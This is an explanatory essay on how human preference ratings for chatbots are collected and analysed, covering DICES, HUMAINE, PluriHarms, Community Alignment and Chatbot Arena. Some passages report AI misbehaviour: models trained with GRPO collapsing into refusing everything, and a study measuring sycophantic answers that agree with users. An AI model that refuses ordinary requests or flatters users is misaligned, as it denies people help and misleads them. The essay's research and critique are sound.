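When everyone rates the same material, differences in topic can't explain differences in their ratings. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States read the same 350 conversations, in which other people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The raters answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply, covering harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy. The team aimed for equal numbers from 12 groups, one for each combination of three age bands and four ethnic categories. People in both the United States and India rated a companion set of 990 conversations.

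After the researchers dropped 19 people for careless work, they had 104 ratings of each of the 350 conversations. Just over 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". In-house safety experts disagreed with the majority on 34% of the conversations, and in most of these the experts found a problem where the majority saw none. The experts define the guidelines for raters, so their judgments are a good check on people hired to apply company policy, but not on a sample of the public.

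Aroyo and colleagues found that some demographic traits mattered more than others. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) analysed the DICES ratings and found that ethnicity, gender and age interact, and that their effects also depend on how harmful a conversation is. Such interactions make comparisons on a single trait misleading. Suppose Asian women flag a reply 10 percentage points more often than Asian men, and white women flag it 10 points less often than white men. If all four groups are the same size, the overall gap between women and men is zero, and a developer that looks only at gender will conclude that it makes no difference.

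*GRASP* (2023) tests for systematic disagreement between groups of raters. It compares how much group members agree with one another and with outsiders, then shuffles the group labels to see how often chance would produce a gap that large. It found such disagreement in two datasets, between groups defined by several traits at once.

DICES provides weak evidence about differences between groups defined by ethnicity, age band and gender together, because its 104 raters average only three or four per combination. Each rater judged 350 conversations, which reveals a lot about how that person rates but doesn't make them more typical of their group.

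Carelessness is also hard to rule out. The researchers counted a rating as unsafe if the rater answered "yes" to any of the questions. If mistakes are independent, someone who ticks "yes" by mistake on 2% of questions would label about 28% of harmless conversations unsafe. Removing careless raters also changed who was in the pool. The team dropped 14 of the 61 men but five of the 62 women, and six of the 29 Black raters but none of the 22 Latino raters. Most of them probably deserved to be dropped, because they rushed or gave every conversation the same label. But a person who sincerely saw nothing unsafe in any of the conversations would have looked like someone who wasn't reading. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they need better ways to separate sincere disagreement from error.

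### Age in the HUMAINE study

Prolific, whose panel supplied PRISM's raters, has also run a much larger study called HUMAINE (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*). In it, 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compared 28 models. Participants chose a topic and sent at least three messages, each of which went to two unnamed models at once. They then picked a winner or declared a tie, overall and on four narrower qualities such as communication style. Prolific recruited from 22 groups, each defined by country and one of age, ethnicity or politics, and collected at least 1,848 comparisons from each group.

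To separate the effects of the three traits, the researchers extended the Bradley–Terry model. The advantage of model $i$ over model $j$ for a particular rater is

$$\eta = (\theta_i - \theta_j) + \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}}\,(\Delta u_i - \Delta u_j)$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the model's general strength, and $\Delta u_i$ is the sum of three adjustments, one each for the rater's age group, ethnicity and politics. For the population ranking, the researchers replaced each rater's adjustments with averages weighted by the groups' shares in census data. This weights the estimated effects instead of the individual raters, but it still assumes, for example, that people over 55 on Prolific resemble other people over 55.

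Age divided people most. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. Among Britons in the same age groups, it ranked second and tenth. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the overall winner, did better with older people. Older people also declared more ties, 12.5% compared with 9.7% for the youngest group.

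The sample is large enough to take the age gap seriously, though with some reservations. Prolific sells access to research participants, so it has a commercial interest in showing that recruitment matters. HUMAINE didn't include gender, education or income among its groups, and one of those might divide people more than age does. The statistical model also adds the effects of age, ethnicity and politics together, so it would miss the kind of interaction seen in DICES. A shift of 2.8 places out of 28 is easy to produce in the lower part of the table, where many models were statistically indistinguishable.

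In the same study, 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety ended in a tie. Most people's ordinary conversations never tested those qualities, so a developer that wants safety ratings would do better to show raters difficult cases, as DICES did.

### Advice on which groups agree

A study of social advice found much less difference between groups. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, wrote 2,262 short dilemmas with the help of a language model, and asked about ten people to choose between two courses of action in each. In one, the manager of a team that fears layoffs is just as frightened as the staff and wonders whether to admit it. (Ninety per cent preferred to hide it.) The researchers built each dilemma so that one action showed more of a trait such as empathy or impulsiveness. They then calculated how often each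 group of raters supported that action. The 550 raters gave these results:

| Trait | Range across nationalities | Range across age groups | Women and men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertiveness | 46–49% | 48–51% | 49% and 49% |
| Emotion regulation | 46–50% | 46–51% | 47% and 48% |
| Empathy | 42% in every group | 41–47% | 41% and 43% |
| Impulsiveness | 41–43% | 41–43% | 42% and 42% |

The largest gap is six points, for people aged 18 to 34, who chose the empathetic action somewhat more often. Even that gap could be partly chance, because each rater supplied about 42 ratings.

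This is good evidence against broad generalisations, such as the idea that women advise more empathy than men. It is weaker evidence that groups agree about particular cases, because each percentage averages over hundreds of dilemmas. If younger raters told the frightened manager to be open and a frightened parent to stay calm, and older raters said the reverse, both groups would have the same average. Most of the raters were American or British, and the breakdown doesn't include ethnicity, religion or politics, so these figures don't show whether a religious and a secular rater would agree about the message from the grieving user.

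### What a group reveals about one person

Suppose that two equally large age groups compare a chatty answer with a terse one. In the younger group 60% prefer the chatty answer, and in the older group 40% do. Someone who has to guess a rater's choice without knowing their age will be right half the time, and knowing it raises this only to 60%. Age explains 4% of the variance in choices:

$$R^2 = \frac{\text{variance between groups}}{\text{total variance}} = \frac{0.1^2}{0.5 \times 0.5} = 0.04$$

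That result is weak for predicting individuals, but a pool of younger raters would choose the chatty answer by a clear majority, while a pool of older raters would reject it. The makeup of the pool can therefore determine what a model learns, even when traits hardly predict individual choices. Treating a group's average as a description of its members is an error called the ecological fallacy.

Raters' traits predict their preferences better when the traits bear directly on the question. In the earlier example, 70% of secular users but only 20% of religious users preferred the secular reply to someone in mourning. Whether a user is religious explains about 25% of the variance in that example, and knowing it raises the accuracy of guessing their preference from 55% to 75%. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, similarly note that in earlier research the effects of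 raters' traits seem strongest when the content concerns the rater's own group, for instance when LGBTQ people judge homophobic posts.

Real data mostly look like the weaker example. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 Americans rated how harmful 150 prompts were, on a scale from 0 (a question about the weather in Seattle) to 100 (a request for help with child trafficking). A language model wrote the prompts, including milder and more severe versions of the same requests, and the researchers deliberately picked many borderline ones. They also recorded each person's demographics, moral values, empathy and experience of online abuse. These traits explained 2.3% of the variance in ratings, or 6.9% when interactions between traits were included, while the content of the prompts explained 27%.

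Most of the traits were still statistically significant. People with more experience of online abuse gave higher harm ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. Ethnicity, income, sexual orientation and the importance of religion had no clear effect on their own. Li and colleagues point out that traits could not have explained much, since most of the variation was between prompts rather than people.

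GPT-4.1 predicted a person's ratings more accurately from that person's other ratings than from the group's averages. When it was given 100 of a rater's judgements, it predicted the other 50 with an average error of 19.6 points. When it was given the whole group's average ratings instead, the average error was 25.4 points. An error of almost 20 points is still large, but people evidently differ in ways that show up in their own ratings. Some of this difference may just be a habit of using the high or low end of the scale.

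Researchers disagree about whether better use of demographics would close the gap. In 2023 Orlikowski and colleagues built models that treated raters differently according to one trait at a time, such as age. These did no better than models without traits or with randomly shuffled groups, according to *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026). That paper found that richer combinations of traits did help substantially, which fits the interactions in DICES and PluriHarms. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites work on both sides, including an analysis of eight datasets in which traits such as age, income and politics explained only a limited part of the differences between raters. The paper suggests looking beyond demographics to hobbies, jobs and relationships.

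For a developer, this means that demographic quotas can guard against a lopsided pool, but can't replace asking many people from each group.

### Whether ratings are preferences at all

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that ratings often don't record an opinion the rater actually holds, and that developers should check for this before they worry about how to combine ratings. They draw on decades of survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave almost random answers when interviewers asked them the same political question at different times. These people had no opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Converse called such answers non-attitudes.

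Other people form an opinion only when someone asks for it, using whatever considerations come to mind. Psychologists call the result a constructed preference. It can depend on wording, as when people respond differently to a treatment described as having a 90% survival rate than to the same treatment described as having a 10% death rate. There is a hint of this in PRISM, where Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between what raters said in the survey about a chatbot's ideal qualities and how they judged those qualities in conversations, though the setting and task design may have contributed.

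Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four types:

| Type | What the rater is doing | Example from PRISM | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Answering without an opinion | One person scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 | Drop it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | Forming a view on the spot | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
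| Measurement artefact | Misreading the task or the answer | A reply that only repeated the user's message got 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | Expressing a real view, perhaps an unsettled one | An answer agreeing with a political opinion got 63 and 85 | Train on it |

A rating that changes from one occasion to the next can still be useful. Someone who picks one answer over another 75% of the time may have a mild preference, which the Bradley–Terry model handles well. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences, but they object that Bradley–Terry can't distinguish a mild preference from no preference, or from a reaction to wording that a developer wouldn't want a language model to learn.

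Steady ratings can also mislead when raters interpret a question differently. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative, another may take it to mean comforting, and each may apply their own reading consistently. A question has measurement invariance if people with the same underlying view give the same answer whichever group they belong to. Without it, two groups may appear to have different values when they have only understood the question differently. PRISM is open to this problem because it deliberately gave raters no guidelines on what makes a good answer.

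### How strong the evidence of inconsistency is

Ghafouri and colleagues compared each person's ratings of pairs of similar prompts and counted a conflict whenever the two scores were at least 15 points apart. The median PRISM rater had conflicting scores on 56.4% of their similar pairs. In PluriHarms the figure was 36.7%, and the paper reports that filtering out inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

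The PRISM figure is probably much too high because the search didn't require the answers to match. It only required the prompts to have a similarity in meaning of at least 0.9, where 1 is identical. Of 136 conflicting pairs examined further, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical answers. In the rest, the rater had given different scores to different answers, as PRISM asked people to do.

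The paper also gives inconsistent counts. In one place it lists 683 similar pairs in PRISM, of which 20% conflict, and in another it lists 43,933 pairs at the same threshold, of which 55% conflict. The median of 56.4% seems to come from the larger set. Since each opening message in PRISM drew up to four different answers, most of those pairs are probably different replies to the same message. The conflict rate also depends on how a conflict is defined. In a broader search, replacing the 15-point rule with one based on twice each rater's typical variation cut PRISM's rate from 54% to 21%.

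In PluriHarms nobody rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers lowered the similarity threshold to 0.7 and found seven pairs of similar prompts. By their own reading, only three of the pairs ask for the same thing. In the other four, one prompt is worse and should get a higher score. In one of these pairs, the first prompt asks how a school records grades and the second asks what personal details the school keeps about pupils. A rater who scored the second prompt 20 points higher was sensible but still added to the 36.7%.

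The three equivalent pairs provide better evidence, with 16.7% of the rating pairs differing by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to do much the same while suppressing automatic shutdown. These ratings are hard to reconcile. But a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and three pairs are too few to show how often wording affects ratings in general.

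The classification into four types is based on 44 cases in PRISM where the prompt, answer and model were identical. The researchers attributed 25 to non-attitudes, 14 to constructed preferences, four to artefacts and one to a genuine but unsettled preference. Every case was chosen because its ratings were inconsistent, so these proportions don't describe ratings in general. The researchers also decided the type partly from the content, reasoning that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting. That reasoning would lead them to class generic content as non-attitudes, as they did in all 18 such cases. The person who scored a greeting 10, 50 and 100 may also have been comparing it with the other answers on the screen. A plain greeting could look much better next to a clumsy one than next to a warm one.

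#### What filtering did

For the filtering test, the researchers needed a measure of each person's inconsistency across all of PluriHarms. They grouped the prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm, and calculated

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of a rater's scores within a theme}}{\text{average variance of equally large random sets of that rater's scores}}$$

A value near 1 means that the theme didn't affect the person's scores. Raters' values averaged well below 1, so most were not answering at random. The steadier half gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the other half. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the results towards leniency instead of just adding noise.

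Another possible explanation is that some people have low inconsistency values because they react to a topic without weighing the request, and such people could easily give higher ratings on average. PluriHarms contains mild and severe prompts on the same theme, which a careful reader should score differently. Someone who gives 90 to everything that mentions children will have a low inconsistency value, while someone who distinguishes a worried parent's question from a predator's will have a higher one.

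The 18.6% figure seems to combine the results of two separate comparisons. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters at a time and took the majority verdict, with a score of 50 as the dividing line. Removing the less steady half of the raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms, or about 11%, and removing the steadier half changed it on 11 prompts. Together these come to 28 prompts, or 18.7%. Verdicts also flip easily on borderline prompts, which make up much of the dataset.

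Even 11% would matter to a developer that relies on five raters per prompt. But a changed verdict isn't necessarily a better one, and Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering or weighting raters in this way improves a reward model. Filtering could also do harm if it removes people who read closely or have more lenient views. After these checks, the evidence still supports a more modest claim, that some people give sharply different scores to the same content and that most preference datasets can't show how often this happens.

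### Unsteady ratings and differences between groups

Random answers tend to make differences between groups look smaller. In the earlier example, 60% of one age group and 40% of the other preferred the chatty answer. If a fifth of the ratings in each group become coin flips, the recorded figures move to 58% and 42%, and the share of variance that age explains drops from 4% to 2.6%. Demographics may therefore predict ratings poorly in part because the ratings are unsteady, and the real differences between groups may be larger than they look.

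If one group answers less consistently than another, the two can appear to differ in opinion when they don't. Suppose 80% of people in each group consider an answer harmful, but a third of the second group picks "harmful" or "not harmful" at random. The share of that group recorded as rating the answer harmful falls to 70%, 10 points below the first group.

Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether raters' traits, including ethnicity, gender, age, education, income, politics and several psychological measures, predicted inconsistency in PluriHarms. All the effects were tiny, and the results for PRISM were similar. This isn't conclusive, given the doubts about their measure, but it makes differences in steadiness a less likely explanation for the gaps between groups in those datasets. The finding also means a developer can't avoid unsteady ratings by recruiting a particular kind of person.

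Repeating questions can reveal how consistent each rater is, as well as who is careless. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that people don't remember their first answer. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a budget of $5,000. Repeats would reveal the rater who scores a greeting 10 and then 100, but not two groups who consistently interpret "harmful" in different ways. To find those groups, a developer has to ask some raters how they understood the question, or test whether people who agree on related questions still answer this one differently.

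## Experiments on the answers raters choose between

A large, balanced pool of careful raters will still produce narrow data if every candidate answer takes the same view. Suppose that half of a chatbot's users are devout and would always choose a religious reply to the grieving user's message, but the model writes one only 4% of the time. If the developer draws four candidates independently, the chance that at least one is religious is

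$$1 - (1 - 0.04)^4 \approx 0.15$$

In the other 85% of cases, devout raters have to pick a secular reply. Religious replies would win only about 7.5% of all choices, although half the raters prefer them. A reward model could in principle learn the even split, but only from the few sets that contain both kinds. Drawing more candidates would help, but raising the chance of including a religious reply from 15% to 60% would take 23 candidates per prompt, far more than most raters would read.

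### How similar models' answers are

Models seem to repeat themselves and one another. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2025) found that models' answers vary much less than the available training data. For instance, models wrote only positive reviews of books that had a mixed reception. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests and found that different models often gave very similar answers. In one example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and the metaphors seemed to fall into two groups, time as a river and time as a weaver.

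Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the original paper set a very low bar by comparing answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, unrelated answers typically score about 0.11. Two answers to the same prompt score about 0.7 even when they express different ideas, and 20% to 32% of such pairs pass the 0.8 mark that the original paper treated as convergence. About 61% of the original paper's pairs passed it, so there is still evidence of some convergence. The finding that the metaphors fell into two groups does not hold up, because among answers from 43 of the original models, 90% used the river and only 3% used weaving.

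Neither paper has a human baseline. The river is an ancient metaphor for time, and people might use it just as often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but suspected that AI had written most of them.

### What 15,000 people preferred

Zhang and colleagues, who built the Community Alignment dataset at Meta, did compare models with people. They measured values rather than similarity of wording, using two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. Inglehart and Welzel used factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying dimensions that account for the pattern of answers to many questions.

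The first dimension runs from traditional to secular-rational values. Traditional values emphasise religion, family ties, deference to authority and national pride, while secular-rational values put more weight on reason and individual choice. The second runs from survival to self-expression values. Survival values stress economic and physical security and are associated with lower trust in outsiders. Self-expression values prioritise concerns such as the environment, gender equality and a say in public decisions.

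The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each national sample matched the country on age, gender, education and region, and the American one also on race. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as "Help me talk to my mom", and picked one of four short answers to each. All four answers came from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. One was the model's default answer. The researchers chose the other three from answers it gave when asked for different perspectives, taking one for each end of a value dimension and one in between. About 70% of the prompts used one of the two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions, and the rest concerned gender roles or individualism.

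On each dimension, a choice scored 1 for the secular-rational or self-expression answer, 0.5 for the balanced answer and 0 for the traditional or survival answer. Each person's score was the average over their choices. In every country the scores centred on the balanced position but spread widely in all directions. The scores were similar across the five countries, even though the two dimensions are known for separating countries. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because requests for travel tips or wedding toasts are less political than the World Values Survey's questions about God and abortion.

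They then gave the same prompts to 21 models, had GPT-4o judge whether each answer fell on one side or the other of the balanced answer that people had seen, and averaged the results for each model. In English, nearly all the models leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. They leaned less strongly that way in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values. For example, when asked to introduce a paper on Wikipedia, a small Llama model wrote about civic engagement and inclusivity in English, but about free access, accuracy and saving time in Hindi.

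#### How to interpret the 41%

The study's headline result is that the models' English answers matched only 41% of people's preference scores. To get this figure, the researchers took the lowest score of any model on each dimension, $m_1$ and $m_2$, and counted the people who scored at least that high on both:

$$\text{share matched} = \frac{\text{number of people with } h_1 \ge m_1 \text{ and } h_2 \ge m_2}{\text{number of people}}$$

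Here $h_1$ and $h_2$ are a person's secular-rational and self-expression scores, so the 41% is the share of people in the same corner as the models. It doesn't mean that people would reject 59% of the models' answers. Requiring both conditions also makes the share small. If the two scores were unrelated and 64% of people met each condition, only 41% would meet both.

The calculation behind the 41% also leaves out every choice of the default Llama answer, so a developer who read only that figure would not know that Americans chose the default 61% of the time. Italians chose it 53% of the time, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%, when random picking would give 25%. Zhang and colleagues excluded the default because it usually leaned secular-rational or self-expression, so including it gave that side two of the four answers. When they put it back, people's scores shifted towards self-expression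 but remained balanced between traditional and secular-rational.

Excluding choices of the default also leaves few choices for each person. A typical American saw about 14 prompts on the two dimensions and, at the overall rate, would have picked the default on eight or nine of them, leaving fewer than three choices per dimension. Someone who picked at random among the three written answers on three prompts would score at most one third or at least two thirds about 74% of the time. Some of the spread among people is therefore due to chance, whereas each model's score averages over all the relevant prompts. The evidence is strong that many people sometimes prefer traditional or survival answers, but weaker on how many do so consistently.

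### Asking one model for four different answers

Developers usually generate candidate answers by running a model several times. A setting called temperature controls how random the model's word choices are, but Zhang and colleagues found that raising it didn't reliably widen the range of values in the answers. When GPT-4o received the message "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" four times, all four replies began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind.

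Their alternative is negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer in a set makes similar answers less likely to be included. They used a single prompt, "Generate four responses that represent diverse values", and the model wrote all four in one output, so each response could depend on the ones before it. GPT-4o's new set included one reply that welcomed the chat, one that asked what was stopping the user from starting, and one that warned that chatting might be another way to delay.

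The instruction doesn't mention religion, security or any other particular value. Even so, the share of four-answer sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, averaged across models, and the share with a survival answer rose from 30% to 53%.

To find out whether this helps training, the researchers took opening messages from PRISM, 5,463 for training and 608 for testing, and built three datasets. One used four independent answers from Llama 3.3 70B, another used PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and the third used a negatively correlated set from Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4o picked the answer in each set that best expressed a target value. The researchers then trained two Llama models on these choices by several methods, and GPT-4o compared the results with the untrained models. These are the win rates for the smaller Llama after DPO:

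| Target value | Independent answers, one model | Independent answers, 21 models | Negatively correlated answers, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

A win rate of 50% means that training made no difference. Using 21 models helped somewhat with traditional and survival values, but much less than asking one model for varied answers. This is probably because the judge often rated the independent answers as equal and the researchers broke ties arbitrarily, so much of that training data would have been random.

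Zhang and colleagues summarise the improvement from fine-tuning as a rise from near chance to around 70–90%, which fits three of the four values. For secular-rational values, the fine-tuned models reached only 55–70%, probably because the untrained models already leaned that way and so could shift less.

### How far the training result goes

In the training experiment, GPT-4o, rather than people, chose the preferred answers and scored the trained models. Zhang and colleagues have a good argument that this doesn't undermine their negative result. If a model can't learn GPT-4o's preferences from independent answers, even when GPT-4o also scores the model, then the answers are the problem. The positive result is weaker, as they acknowledge, because it shows that a model can learn what GPT-4o labels as traditional values, which may not be what a devout user wants. On a hand-labelled test, GPT-4o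 was right about 86% of the time on the traditional dimension and 78% on the survival dimension.

The comparison is also more reliable for some training methods than for others. Models trained on independent answers with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, tended to collapse into refusing everything. To prevent this, the researchers often used a heavier penalty for drifting from the starting model, up to eight times the penalty used for negatively correlated answers. A heavier penalty pushes the win rate towards 50% regardless of the data. DPO with the smaller Llama used the same penalty throughout, so its large gains are the best evidence that the candidate answers caused the improvement.

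The researchers had also chosen the two value dimensions in advance. They had some basis for this, because these dimensions stood out in a pilot where about 200 people per country wrote their own ideal answers. But raters may differ just as much over humour, bluntness or how much advice they want, and the experiment didn't test whether asking for diverse values helps a model learn those preferences.

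A model asked for diverse values may also produce caricatures. One of Llama's replies to the procrastinating user began "As someone who values productivity", and a model steered towards secular-rational values twice called itself a critical thinker when asked about organic food. These labels make the judge's task easier but don't improve the answer. The judge's definition of survival values is also unflattering, since it includes low trust and low tolerance. A person who chooses a cautious answer about money may not want a chatbot that is suspicious of foreigners. If devout raters see only a clumsy imitation of their faith, they may reject it and appear to prefer the secular reply.

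Asking for variety sometimes has little effect. When asked for four diverse replies about procrastination, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B wrote four that all agreed to chat. Schaeffer and colleagues found something similar when they reworded requests for metaphors to encourage originality. The answers became less alike by their similarity measures, and the most common idea became less dominant, but the number of distinct ideas didn't clearly rise. They still drew each answer separately, so the result doesn't directly test negatively correlated sampling. It suggests that developers should check whether the answers in a set differ in position as well as in wording.

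Negatively correlated sampling deliberately adds answers that the starting model hardly ever gives. Oko and colleagues found that the worst-case loss from RLHF grows when preference data contain such answers. A developer may have to accept some of that risk to learn about preferences that the model's usual answers never reveal.

### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues used the method to collect 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 raters in the same five countries, up from almost 200,000 comparisons in their 2025 workshop version. Of the 233,319 comparisons, 66% were in languages other than English. For the opening message of each conversation, raters chose among three negatively correlated answers and one default. In later turns, all four answers were negatively correlated. The instructions told raters to follow their own opinions and ignore what the company might want.

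Raters responded to prepared prompts and then wrote their own. The prepared prompts allow direct comparisons between raters but avoid some of the subjects on which values matter most. The researchers had Llama write them and told it to leave out politics, physical health, and mental or emotional health, so a message about grief would probably appear only if a rater wrote one.

These raters are less representative than the separate YouGov sample. They came through a data-labelling company, which struggled to meet its demographic targets. In India, 69% were men. People over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by video call. Zhang and colleagues ran a second round of recruitment, then chose a subset of 2,215 people balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. Most groups in this subset are within five percentage points of their targets, but the over-55s in France and Italy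 are off by up to ten.

The YouGov sample also matched each country on education, but the balanced subset does not. About three quarters of the subset's American raters had finished a post-secondary degree or course, or had gone on to graduate study. All raters needed some English, because the instructions were in English and they had to explain their choices in it. The Hindi comparisons therefore come from Hindi speakers who know English, and Zhang and colleagues warn against treating the subset as fully representative.

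### Uses of the dataset in 2026

Other projects have begun to use the data. *PALMs* (2026) describes training a separate model for each country, with 192,696 preference pairs for India and 94,380 for Brazil. (A choice among four answers yields three pairs.)

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for signs of sycophancy by having a language model grade how far each answer agreed with the user. Their paper is another Meta project and shares several authors with the original. In HH, raters preferred the more agreeable answer 10.6 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment. Part of the contrast comes from ties, which made up 70% of Community Alignment's pairs. With ties removed, the more agreeable answer still won about 59% of the time in the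 two older datasets, compared with 52% in Community Alignment.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that representative pools and diverse sampling may help capture people's objections to undue agreement. Their comparison can't separate those two causes, because the datasets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions.

In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues at Cornell (2026) criticise Community Alignment for covering few non-Western countries and for mostly recording preferences between generic assistant answers, without isolating the values behind them. They instead generated preference data from a large international values survey. Models trained on their data matched five countries' cultural profiles more closely than models trained on Community Alignment. The comparison was somewhat uneven because Community Alignment has no raters in three of those countries (Japan, Malaysia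 and Zimbabwe). Its raters also gave personal opinions on mostly everyday matters, where the YouGov survey had found little difference between nations.

Unlike Zhang and colleagues, Agarwal and colleagues asked people to judge the trained models. In India, Brazil and Japan, 176 evaluators found the answers of models trained on PLURAL more typical of their country's values than the alternatives. But this tested a different dataset, and people wouldn't always choose a typical answer. To test negatively correlated sampling directly, researchers would have the same raters choose from both kinds of candidate set, then train a model on each set of choices and ask new people which model they prefer.

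## Where the data come from and where the model will be used

A developer that recruits a good mix of people and shows them varied answers learns only what those people prefer in one setting. Someone paid by the hour to judge short English chats may prefer different answers from a user who sends the same message and will act on the reply.

Researchers struggle to observe real use and control it at the same time. Dai describes a talk by Serina Chang at the Berkeley workshop that treated naturalism and control as a direct trade-off. Usage logs show what people ask when nobody has set them a task, but not why they asked or what happened afterwards. Researchers who recruit participants can ask about both, but those participants are using the model because they were recruited to do so.

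### English ratings for an assistant in Brazil

Suppose a company wants to build a Portuguese-language assistant for people with depression in Brazil. It trains a reward model on a translation of PRISM, because PRISM is public and describes its raters well. Most of the conditions under which PRISM was collected don't match those in which the assistant will be used.

| Part of the setting | In PRISM | In the assistant | What fails to carry over |
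|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Discuss any topic, a personal value or a controversy | Get help with depression | Judgements of replies to someone in distress, which are probably few |
| Language | English | Brazilian Portuguese | Reactions to tone and to local expressions, such as *nervos* ("nerves") for several kinds of distress |
| Country | Raters from many countries | Brazil | Which clinics, crisis lines and legal protections an answer should mention |
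| Length | Answers of about 50 words | As long as the user needs | Preferences about detailed explanations |
| Duration | About 70 minutes in all, and 3.4 turns per conversation | Weeks or months | Whether users recover, or come to depend on the assistant |
| Reason for taking part | £9 an hour | A need for help | How much people disclose and how patient they are |
| Consequences | Almost none for the rater | Users may delay treatment | Any penalty for advice that pleases at first and does harm later |

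Some preferences should carry over, such as a liking for clear answers that address the question, but others may carry over when they shouldn't. Kirk and colleagues found that PRISM's raters gave significantly lower scores to refusals. Scoring refusals lower is reasonable when the question is about abortion law, but this assistant should sometimes refuse, for instance when a user asks how to double a dose without telling a doctor.

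A legal assistant trained on translated preference data could learn to prefer false answers, because an answer about eviction can be correct in Ohio and false in São Paulo.

### Two rankings of the same models

Kirk and colleagues also applied PRISM's ranking method to votes from Chatbot Arena, so the method can't explain differences between the two rankings. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than on the Arena, while open models such as Zephyr 7B did significantly better.

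They suggest three possible causes. The Arena's prompts lean towards tasks and code, whereas PRISM asked for conversations about values and controversies. The raters also came from different places and had different incentives, since PRISM paid its raters and Arena visitors come for their own reasons. Zephyr's results within PRISM support the topic explanation, because it did well on controversial subjects but not in free conversations.

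The form of the answers may have mattered too. PRISM's raters marked down phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions", though less than outright refusals. A model that often uses such phrases would be marked down more for them when people ask for opinions than when they ask for code. PRISM's 50-word limit also disadvantaged models that are best at long, detailed answers. Because these factors all differed at once, nobody can tell how much each contributed. To find out, researchers could have one group of people rate answers to both kinds of prompt.

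### Who votes on Chatbot Arena

Berkeley researchers launched the Arena in 2023, and it became a company, LMArena, in 2025. Anyone can vote on the site by picking the better of two answers, declaring a tie or rejecting both. Voters learn which models wrote the answers only after voting. The site had collected more than 4.2 million votes by October 2025, according to *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025).

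Caoui describes the voters as a specialised group of researchers, engineers and technically minded early adopters. The released data include no profile of them, and the 2025 votes identify a visitor only within a single session. Researchers therefore can't tell how many votes came from the same person, which they need to know to estimate an effective sample size.

Most Arena visitors vote after short conversations. In the 241,768 votes from mid-2024 and mid-2025 that Caoui analysed, conversations averaged 1.31 turns, whereas the median in the HUMAINE study was six. Petrova and colleagues criticise the Arena for relying on such brief contact and on volunteers. A visitor who votes after one answer can't tell which model would lose track of a longer conversation.

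*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) cites an analysis of 33,000 Arena conversations that found dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. It also reports that about a fifth of the single-turn prompts sent to Cohere's models were duplicates or near-duplicates. The mix of languages changes quickly. The share of prompts in Chinese rose to 16.4% in March 2024, when the Arena introduced a Chinese leaderboard, and fell to 6.2% by January 2025.

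### The Leaderboard Illusion and the Arena's reply

Companies quote Arena rankings when they launch models, so they have a reason to train those models to please Arena's visitors. Singh and colleagues combined records of about 2 million votes on 243 models and argued that a few large companies had much better opportunities to do this. Several of them work at Cohere, whose models also compete on the leaderboard.

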